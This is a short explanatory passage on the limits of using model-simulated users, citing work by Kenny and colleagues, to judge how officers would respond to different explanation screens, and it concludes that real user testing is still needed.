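Running a model more times makes its answer more stable but doesn't bring it closer to what officers would do. Kenny and colleagues found that samples of 100 reproduced about 93% of the pairwise rankings in a model's full results, but those rankings were also the model's own.

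Kenny and colleagues say their simulated-user method should complement user testing, not replace it, and that it works best when the explanations being compared are very different. The council wants to know whether adding one line, such as "120 of 4,000", changes what officers do, and simulated rankings are least reliable for such small differences. Simulated users could help the council discard confusing drafts, but it would still need to test the final screen with officers to find out whether it reduces over-reliance.
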